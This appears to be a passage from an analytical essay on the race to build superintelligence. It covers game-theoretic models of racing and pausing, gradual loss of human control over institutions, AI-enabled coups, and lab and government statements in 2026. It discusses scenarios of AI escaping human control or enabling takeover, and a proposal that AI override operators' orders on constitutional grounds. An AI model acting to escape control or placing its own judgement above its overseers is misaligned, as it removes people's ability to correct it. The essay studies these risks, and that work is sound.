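Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as a soldier can refuse an illegal order. Working out those principles would take time and require political philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers, but a race would force the project to work quickly, in secret and without public input. They also raise the possibility that no design would be enough, because republican government works by dividing and limiting power, and some power may be too great to limit. If so, the best possible outcome would be rule by a kind despot.

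The argument's premise, which supporters of racing share, is that the winner gains a decisive advantage, but the conclusion about democracy may hold even if the advantage is smaller. James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, but American citizens and courts have no such deterrent against their own government, so an AI that could not defeat China might still be enough for a coup in Washington.

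Aschenbrenner would rely on the safeguards that already govern nuclear weapons. These safeguards are a fair reason to prefer a government project to one run by a chief executive, but they depend on people, including the officers the AI could replace. The government would have to build similar safeguards into the AI while it still needed the officers.

If an AI is designed to refuse illegal orders, somebody has to decide which orders are illegal. The courts lose part of their function if the AI decides, while leaving the decision to the president offers little protection against illegal orders from the president. The AI could follow the courts' rulings, but its designers would then have to decide in advance what it should do if the president ignored the courts or replaced the judges.

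### Handing over the work bit by bit

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody plotted against them and each AI did what its operators asked. They identify rivalry between states as one of the main pressures in that direction. A country that relied on people for its defence, economic planning and diplomacy might fall behind one that let AI do more of this work. They cite MacInnes and others, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

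Suppose a defence ministry first uses AI to summarise intelligence. The summaries are good, so it asks for recommendations. Officers who overrule them turn out to be wrong more often than the AI, and checking takes hours while a rival responds in minutes. The ministry then lets the AI act unless somebody objects. Young officers no longer learn to do the analysis, so after ten years nobody can object with any confidence, even though each decision along the way was sensible and the minister is still formally in charge.

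Drago and Laine are more concerned with what leaders would do once they no longer needed ordinary people. They compare AI to oil, which can let a government grow rich while neglecting its citizens, and call the effect the "intelligence curse". States and companies that got their wealth from AI would have less reason to invest in people or listen to them. Leaders might do very well out of this, whereas in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, even leaders could end up approving decisions they did not understand.

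The loss could happen while living conditions improve. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer and safer but keep losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy. Relative disempowerment could hide the approach of the absolute kind. Crime might fall and public services improve while the government became less able to hear complaints and less worried about them.

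One commonly proposed remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and share the money with everyone. This would help people who lost their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make people who once funded the state depend on it for their income. They could still vote, but they would no longer have taxes or labour to withhold, and the state could stop their payments.

A country that insisted on keeping people in charge would have to give up some of the benefits of AI. If other countries did not do the same, the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be temporary measures that need international support. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of human influence.

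The transition might also be less gradual. An AI able to run an entire economy could probably also run a war or a coup, so a country could lose control suddenly even if it had reached that point slowly.

### States that are too strong or too weak

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only while the state and society are both strong enough to keep each other in check, a balance they call the narrow corridor. They call a state that dominates society a Despotic Leviathan and one too weak to govern an Absent Leviathan. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to trace countries' histories in these terms. In the results, Britain stays in the corridor, China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with a weak state and a weak society. This mostly agrees with Acemoglu and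 Robinson's book, though the models may have learned its categories during training.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier argued in 2025 that advanced AI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. A government with automated surveillance and automated officials could become too strong for its citizens to resist. Or companies and private groups could become so capable that the government could no longer make them obey the law, and people might stop seeing the government as legitimate.

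The way a country races may affect which danger it faces. A secret government project concentrates AI in the state, while a race between private companies may leave the state dependent on whichever company wins. The legislature loses influence in both cases, to the president in the first and to a company in the second.

Giving everyone powerful AI would help citizens stand up to their government, but it would also help terrorists, and fear of terrorism is an argument for central control. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely while protecting the world against misuse, partly so that governments have less reason to centralise it. This is sensible if defences can keep up, but a government that fears losing a race may centralise AI before it knows whether they can.

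### Reasons to expect institutions to survive

Institutions have adapted to new technology before. After machines took over weaving and farm work, governments went on to run schools, pensions and health systems. They might find new work in supervising AI and sharing out the wealth it creates. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A person still has to decide what a calculator should calculate, whereas AI may both make that decision and do the arithmetic.

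AI may also leave institutions less time to adapt. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that change could outpace social and political institutions. If change came ten times faster than usual, fifty years of it would take only five years, about one parliamentary term.

The comparison with oil is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most published research finds that oil harms politics, but some careful studies find no effect, an effect only in certain conditions, or even a benefit. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remained one, and the United States would also begin with established institutions. *Defying the resource curse* (Hertog, 2010) found that several Gulf monarchies had built highly profitable and well-managed state companies, and attributed this partly to their rulers' freedom to set economic policy as they chose. A state that lived on AI profits might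 likewise be well run but hard for its citizens to influence.

People may also insist that humans make certain decisions. A defendant may want a judge who can understand shame and fear, even if an AI makes fewer mistakes, and voters may want a leader they can remove. This could keep humans in office for a long time, but whether they would still decide anything depends on how they work. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The British monarch has to approve every bill that Parliament passes, but no monarch has refused since the early eighteenth century.

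Drago and Laine list regulation, trade unions, sceptical managers and cost among the things that could slow the adoption of AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could replace good judgement, institutions would have fewer staff but would not be obsolete.

Rivalry weakens these barriers most in armies, intelligence agencies and AI companies. A court can wait ten years to adopt a new system, but a general who thinks China has already adopted one will not want to wait. Soldiers could therefore lose their power to refuse long before judges lose theirs. Delay is still valuable if soldiers, officials and engineers use it to demand rules about whom the AI will obey, while they still have leverage.

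The best reason to doubt the argument is that people and institutions often keep power after they have stopped being useful. Landlords can collect rent without working the land, and retired people vote and draw pensions. Similarly, Congress could keep its authority even if AI could write better laws, as long as the law gave Congress that authority and the people with weapons respected the law.

This objection shows that obsolescence is not inevitable. But landlords rely on courts and police, and pensioners have younger relatives who work and expect to retire one day. Advanced AI could weaken all of these groups at once. Control of force also protects the person giving orders better than it protects that person's institution. A president with an obedient AI army could keep his office while Congress, the generals and his own party lost any means of restraining him. The Constitution would still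 give Congress the power to declare war, but that power would mean little unless the AI refused to fight without a vote of Congress.

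## Whether developers see their own obsolescence, and what it does to the race

A general who expected AI to replace his army might be less keen to build it. That would slow the race only if people like him saw the danger to their own institution and feared this more than losing to a rival. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote the hopeful view that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". People inside the competing institutions often talk about the stakes, but they mostly mean human extinction or humanity as a whole losing control. They have said much less about what a safe AI would do to their own company, army or party.

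### Company leaders and staff

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Two days earlier a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. Wang concluded that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field. He expected it to automate AI research soon because he considered that work much easier than the proof. According to the American state broadcaster VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

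Wang also criticised what he called lazy thinking in his industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He wanted companies to leave the "default path", but Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he did not say whether Meta was on it. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he defended Meta's record the next day. He said the company had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all labs to use most of their compute to serve customers rather than to let AI improve itself. If labs did that, their researchers would probably stay useful for longer.

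In 2025 Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The blogger thezvi discussed the paper in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* and called superintelligence "an existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it". That view limits the threat to those who lose the race, whereas Wang's later essay does not exempt the winner, though he warns about society rather than Meta's own future.

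OpenAI has come close to the idea several times. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it said that within ten years AI might do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

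Altman and Brockman still seem to expect companies like theirs to survive. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that they want a market in which many AI companies succeed. In April, Altman had contrasted a future where a few companies hold power with one where ordinary people do. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, OpenAI could remain a central supplier in the second future too, because people would get their power by using its AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher. If it succeeds, its staff will lose much of the leverage they used to bring Altman back in 2023.

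Dario Amodei is more doubtful about institutions in general. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the coming change "turbulent and inevitable" and thought it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems were mature enough for so much power. Critics have accused his company, Anthropic, of planning to hand power to AI, and he replied at length on X in November. *AI #197*, another post by thezvi, argues that people can oppose a handover without having a plan to prevent one. Strong pressures would push people towards a handover even if the AI were aligned, and the known alternatives may look worse.

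Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve its successors. The delay is too short to save anyone's job, but it limits how fast the company automates its own research.

Staff often speak more bluntly than their leaders. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) describes interviews by Palisade Research, an advocacy group, with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at two of those companies, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Vishal Maini said that when he joined Google DeepMind, nobody there could discuss extinction with outsiders. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that its staff see no danger.

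Herbst also counted the pronouns used for AI in interviews. Four researchers said "they" about four times in ten before the summer of 2026, and seven times in ten by September. In their interviews that year, Altman and Amodei said "it" nineteen times in twenty. Herbst thinks the old fear was about who would control AI, and that researchers now also fear that nobody will. The count supports this only weakly, because it covers just six people and the September interviewers asked the researchers directly about extinction.

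### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

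In the basic model, this amounts to a promise of almost no enmity towards a careful rival. If OpenAI kept it, the race would also have one fewer competitor.

The promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. It had survived the company's 2025 restructuring, according to a table in the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring. But Altman (2026) did not repeat it in *Our principles*, published that April. He wrote only that there would be "periods" when OpenAI needed to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He also said that OpenAI's principles might change, and promised to be open about when and why.

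OpenAI can keep the promise without ever acting on it, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is likely to succeed. A company that believes it is the safest developer will rarely find a rival that qualifies. The promise also covers only a rival that is about to get there first, so two companies that are nearly level could both keep racing without breaking such a promise. When capabilities are public, the basic model predicts the most danger in this situation.

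### Governments and armed forces

Soldiers have as much reason as anyone to worry about AI that could do their work. But when David Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, they did not expect the United States to prevent it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Chalmers added that, by this reasoning, the US government would see real risks in American AI but far greater ones in Chinese AI.

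The West Point discussion shows that people can see a serious danger and still favour going ahead, but it is weaker evidence about whether they foresee their own obsolescence. Chalmers reported it in a footnote to a philosophy paper and did not say whether anyone there had considered what the AI would do to the Army. The cadets and staff also seem to have compared American AI with foreign AI without considering an agreement under which neither country built it.

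American politicians have heard the warnings. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about how a race with China could end in disaster. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted Wang's essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump sounded much less worried at a summit in Shenzhen that November. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

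According to VOA, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The written statements released after their talks did not mention this. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Such an agreement could preserve a role for officers, but it doesn't say which humans must be involved, so a president could satisfy it by approving every strike alone, even though his generals would have lost their power.

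Chinese leaders have paid close attention to political control of AI. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Such rules protect the Communist Party from what citizens might read and write, but they would not protect party officials from a leader who could govern with AI instead of them.

### Why seeing the danger may change little

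Leaders might recognise that AI threatens their institution and still ignore the threat because they expect to leave before it arrives. Suppose an official thinks his ministry will lose a fifth of everything it values to AI, but sees only a one in four chance that this will happen while he is in office. If he cares only about his own term, he will treat the loss as a twentieth. He would count the full loss from losing the race to China next year, because he expects to still be in office.

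Personal gain works in a similar way. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had before, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Founders and employees who own shares can get rich long before AI makes the company's staff unnecessary. But personal gain does not explain everything these companies do. Eleven days after the sale, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until 2027, and Altman cited safety concerns, as WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports.

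Other leaders don't believe they will become obsolete. Some doubt that AI will become capable enough to replace them, and others expect it to replace everyone's work except their own. Their disbelief isn't always foolish, because institutions often keep their power after they have stopped being useful. A chief executive may also think he can decide later how much to hand over to AI, although refusing would put him at a disadvantage in a race.

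The most persuasive reason to ignore the danger is the West Point argument. If a rival's AI would end the institution anyway, its leaders don't seem to save it by holding back. Herbst thinks the heads of the AI companies reason this way about each other, since each believes he is the safest person to be in charge. The basic model can show how far the argument holds.

### Adding obsolescence to the basic model

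Armstrong and colleagues did not consider obsolescence, so the following arithmetic extends their model. Let d be what an institution loses when AI makes it obsolete.

If the institution loses d whoever wins, its own safe victory is worth 1 − d instead of 1, and a rival's is worth 1 − e − d instead of 1 − e. A disaster is still worth 0. Dividing everything by 1 − d makes a victory worth 1 again, so that the old formulas apply. Effective enmity is then

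e/(1 − d)

This is higher than e, although the institution dislikes its rival no more than before. It has less to lose from a disaster, so it will accept a greater risk of disaster to win.

An institution might instead lose d only through its own victory. For example, a company's own AI might replace its staff, while defeat would leave them selling ordinary software. Winning is then less attractive, and effective enmity falls to

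(e − d)/(1 − d)

Many leaders probably believe the opposite, that only a rival's victory would end their institution. Effective enmity is then e + d. The table compares these beliefs, assuming both competitors hold the same belief in each case, with µ = 1, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2.

| What would make the institution obsolete | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster, no information | Risk of disaster, public information |
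|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Only a rival's victory | 0.7 | 29% | 54% |
| Anyone's victory | 0.625 | 20% | 49% |
| Only its own victory | 0.375 | 0% | 33% |

Whether leaders' recognition of their own obsolescence makes the race safer depends on what they believed before. If they had never considered obsolescence, learning that anyone's victory would bring it raises the risk from 0 to 20 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability. If they already thought a rival's victory would finish their institution, learning that their own would too lowers the risk from 29 to 20 percent. People who talk about defending their country's institutions by winning probably start from the second belief, so telling them about obsolescence may help a little.

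The West Point argument is therefore partly right. An institution that is doomed whoever wins still prefers to win as long as e is above zero, and it takes more risk than one that is safe either way. But it has less reason to race than when its leaders thought winning would save it.

### Adding the option to pause

In the basic model, somebody always builds the AI. A pause changes the effect of obsolescence, because an institution keeps its function until somebody builds the AI that would replace it.

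Suppose that two competitors with no information can each race or pause, and that a joint pause is worth 0.6 to both. That figure is only an illustration. If one of them races alone, it takes full precautions, since it has nobody to beat. If both race, they choose the safety level from the basic model, and each wins half the time. Enmity is again 0.5, and each loses d whoever wins. The payoffs to one competitor are:

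| Loss from obsolescence (d) | It races alone | Both pause | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0 |

With no obsolescence, both sides do better by racing than by pausing together, so they have nothing to negotiate about. When d is 0.2, both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would still gain by breaking the pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need inspections and penalties. When d is 0.5, even racing alone is worth less than a joint pause. Neither side would want to cheat if it trusted the other to pause, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

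Obsolescence lowers the value of every outcome of the race, but not the value of waiting. It therefore gives competitors more reason to agree on a pause than to take care within a race. If they fail to agree, recognising the danger may do harm. When d is 0.5, a race between the two competitors carries a 50 percent risk of disaster, compared with zero when d is 0.

This conclusion depends on a pause protecting the institution. Suppose a third country has an even chance of finishing a safe AI while the two wait, and that losing to it would be as bad for each of them as losing to the other. When d is 0.2, a joint pause is then worth only 0.45, hardly more than the 0.44 from racing. A pause may also be worth much less to a company than to a state. The US government could wait ten years for superintelligence and still collect taxes, but an AI company with impatient investors might not last that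 long.

The conclusion also fails if the decision-makers do not share their institution's loss. A president may see the obsolescence of Congress and the generals as a reason to race if he expects an obedient AI to free him from them. A founder may see his staff's obsolescence the same way if he expects to keep his shares after they have gone. Some developers might welcome the end of their own institution if they thought a friendly AI would serve everyone better.

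Leaders who believe that winning would save them are also harder to bring to an agreement. For them, racing alone is still worth 1, however much they would lose to a rival, so they always gain by breaking a pause if nobody catches them. A pause could rest on trust alone only if they accepted that their own AI could replace them. Even then, each side would need some way to know that the other had stopped. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it already makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

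## When rivals can agree to slow down

Rivals can agree to slow down if each prefers joint restraint to what it could gain by cheating, and if each would learn in time if the other cheated. In 2026, AI companies and the American and Chinese governments made several agreements about safety, but none limits the speed of development.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing leads to a trust dilemma, in which each side holds back if it expects the other to. People who favour racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma instead. Their case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman ask what a government that accepts both assumptions should expect from a race, without defending the assumptions themselves.

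On this argument, the United States should expect a serious risk that China would attack its superintelligence project, and there are only three ways around that risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but this is unlikely to work. Or China might leave the project alone because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

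The same government should also worry about losing control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. A sudden leap is also when control is hardest, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Their argument shows that the risk is higher if the advantage is real, but that risk could still be fairly low.

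Even an AI that stayed under control could let a few people overpower the government that paid for it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would rather nobody built superintelligence, and they illustrate this with the payoffs below. Each cell gives State A's number first. (Their printed table seems to use the opposite order.)

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
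| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that State B holds back. State A can expect 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. It should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. If joint restraint were worth only 3, State A would have to be more than 50 percent sure that State B would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, State A would race even if State B were certain to hold back.

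### A state that would race anyway

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to build it, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of the AI. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would either escape control or leave the United States at China's mercy. A government that cares only about its own survival regards those two outcomes as equally bad, so it chooses the 10 percent risk and goes ahead, even though it is risking everyone's life.

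An agreement could reverse this decision. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent, the United States would be safer holding back. A cut of a little more than half would be enough.

Inspections help less if a government wants supremacy for its own sake. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mostly want to be safe. But suppose a state values sole possession of superintelligence at 12 instead of 2, even after allowing for the risks of war and disaster. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth more to it than joint restraint, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This preference is not irrational. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump was still telling reporters in November that whoever wins AI wins. A leader who believes that may accept a good deal of extra danger.

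### Four outcomes of a race between two states

In May 2026 the philosopher Edward Roussel and six co-authors published a model that allows for such a leader. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they ask how bad a disaster would have to be before states that want supremacy chose to pause. The answer depends on four quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so W does the same work as enmity in the basic model.
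- C, the cost of losing control. A disaster is worth −C to both sides, and C can be greater than 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more luck decides who wins.

Each state either races, which brings a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which is perfectly safe. A pause is temporary, and one of the states still eventually builds superintelligence, but with full precautions.

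Let r be the risk from racing, and q the probability that the rival wins when both states make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−r/σ))/r − 1

It pauses even against a rival that races if

C ≥ W × q × (1 − r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1)/r − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which Roussel and colleagues use for well-informed enemies, the formulas give these outcomes:

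| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0. If C is then 2, disaster is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. In the basic model, disaster is no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. This in effect sets C at 0, so the model could not produce most of this table.

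Equal states need trust when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. A state that is 0.2 ahead has an 88 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause, so racing adds danger and gains it little. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and at C = 2 the gamble is worthwhile. American officials fear this outcome. In the model, though, the leader still prefers to pause, since it wins 62 percent of the time without causing a disaster.

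A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can trust each other to pause once C is above about 0.8, instead of 1.6. More uncertainty also helps, because a state that is less sure of winning a sprint has less reason to start one. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up after the Bletchley summit. This is decent evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about the American government, which has since dropped the word "safety"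 from its institute's name. Leaders who fear that AI will make their own institutions obsolete have another reason to pause, which the model leaves out.

### The assumed risk of 15 percent

The 15 percent is a guess based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. An older survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5 percent. None of these figures measures the model's actual input, which is how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. The model also assumes that a pause removes the whole risk, although nobody knows whether more time would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

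Changing the figure has a surprising effect. As in the basic model, a state that gives up more safety also gains more speed, so r measures the head start from racing as well as the danger. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Risk from racing | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
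| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A riskier race makes states more willing to pause together but less willing to pause alone. Someone who thinks racing is very dangerous should therefore care more about agreements and inspections, and expect less from one country setting an example. This assumes that a riskier race is also a faster one. If racing were riskier but no faster, states would be more willing to pause both together and alone.

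### Two firms that can change speed

States and companies can also slow down for a while, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this. Two firms choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety. During that time, both firms face a constant or rising chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

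In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves. They compare a pattern in which both firms race at top speed for ever with one they call pacing, in which a firm that is ahead may wait for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together at the same pace as safety.

The result depends on the hazard, or the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race from the safety line:

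- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

An agreement to slow down can help when the hazard from racing falls between two limits. The lower limit is the extra growth each firm gets when both race instead of slowing down. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms do better by racing even with the risk included, so they have no reason to agree. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. Between these limits, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither wants to do it alone. In one example from this range, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a time, a difference of about 1.5 percent, so it keeps racing.

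With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at 90 percent of top speed, the limits are hazards of 0.1 and 0.2, or yearly risks of about 10 and 18 percent if time is measured in years. When safety advances at half of top speed, the limits rise to 39 and 63 percent. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier, because firms that wait for it give up less growth.

Timing also matters, because an agreement that would hold this year might not hold after another two years of racing. If AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, since safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

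### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Companies tend to keep new models internal at first, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a fixed delay before each firm can see what the other has built. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead it can keep even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. If the safe pace is half the top speed, a firm that cheats during a six-month delay gets ahead by three months' work at full speed.

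Firms never pace at a low hazard, however long cheating takes to detect, while at a high hazard pacing can last regardless of the delay. In the middle range, it lasts only if each firm detects cheating quickly enough. With safety at half of top speed, α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.7, the formula allows a delay of about two and a half months, rising to about seven months at a hazard of 0.9. These hazards are too high to be realistic, but they illustrate the useful result that firms must detect cheating sooner when the shared danger is smaller.

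Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on models before release. These reports would let firms see what a rival is doing and punish cheating, so openness is most useful once the firms have an agreement to enforce. In the basic model, by contrast, teams cannot respond to each other, and public information often makes a close race more dangerous.

The model describes companies that seek profit, and Fudenberg and Koh write only that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". A government would presumably count the lives lost in a disaster as well as the lost income, which would make pacing easier. But it can hide a project for longer than a company can, and it may want military superiority more than steady growth.

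### What inspectors could see

Arms control is rare partly because inspections reveal too much, a point Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An inspector has to see enough to know that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Treaties work best for technologies whose military uses are easy to tell from civilian ones and which are not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

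AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to control, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. Satellites could find these data centres without revealing anything new to a rival. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into the chips could add further checks. States could keep the computers that train the most powerful models away from those that run military AI, so that inspecting one would reveal little about the other.

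The argument is stronger on counting chips than on finding out what they are used for, since the same general model may be a product this year and a step towards superintelligence next year. An agreement to cap the computing power used for training would therefore be easier to check than a ban on pursuing a particular aim. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

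They also expect little need for punishment, since a country that broke the agreement would only restart a race it wanted to avoid. That threat deters cheating only if the rival would find out before the cheating country gained a decisive advantage.

Opposed blocs can most naturally start with checks made from outside each other's facilities, because neither side has to let the other's officials near its methods. Similar countries can allow much closer inspection. Britain could let American evaluators test its unreleased models without fearing for its independence, and companies under the same government can accept the same inspectors. Similar countries also need such checks less, except when they are nearly level in the race.

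### Sharing the benefits

A country has less reason to race if it will get much of what it wants without winning. The best-known model for such an agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament.

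The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty in the middle of the Cold War while keeping their own weapons, so opposed blocs can cooperate to limit everyone else. A similar AI treaty could offer medicines, cheap access to powerful models and a share of the profits to countries that agreed not to build superintelligence. This would suit middle powers better than China. A bargain between the two leading powers is harder to reach because the one behind may think it can catch up.

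Sharing chips is risky because the country that receives them could use them to break the agreement. Sharing access to a finished model is less risky because the owner can cut it off, but a rival may not want to depend on access it could lose. The two sides would also have to share the benefits while both were holding back, because whichever side won the race could break a promise to share later.

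American policy has mostly moved the other way. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The day before, the State Department announced a declaration on AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the ten countries will work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokesperson said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

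### Joint projects

Rivals that build an AI together don't race each other to build it. Some writers cited by Katzke and Futerman want a single international project to develop superintelligence. But partners in a joint project see all of each other's work on it. If the partnership breaks down, each keeps what it has learned, and the race resumes with the rivals closer in capability than before.

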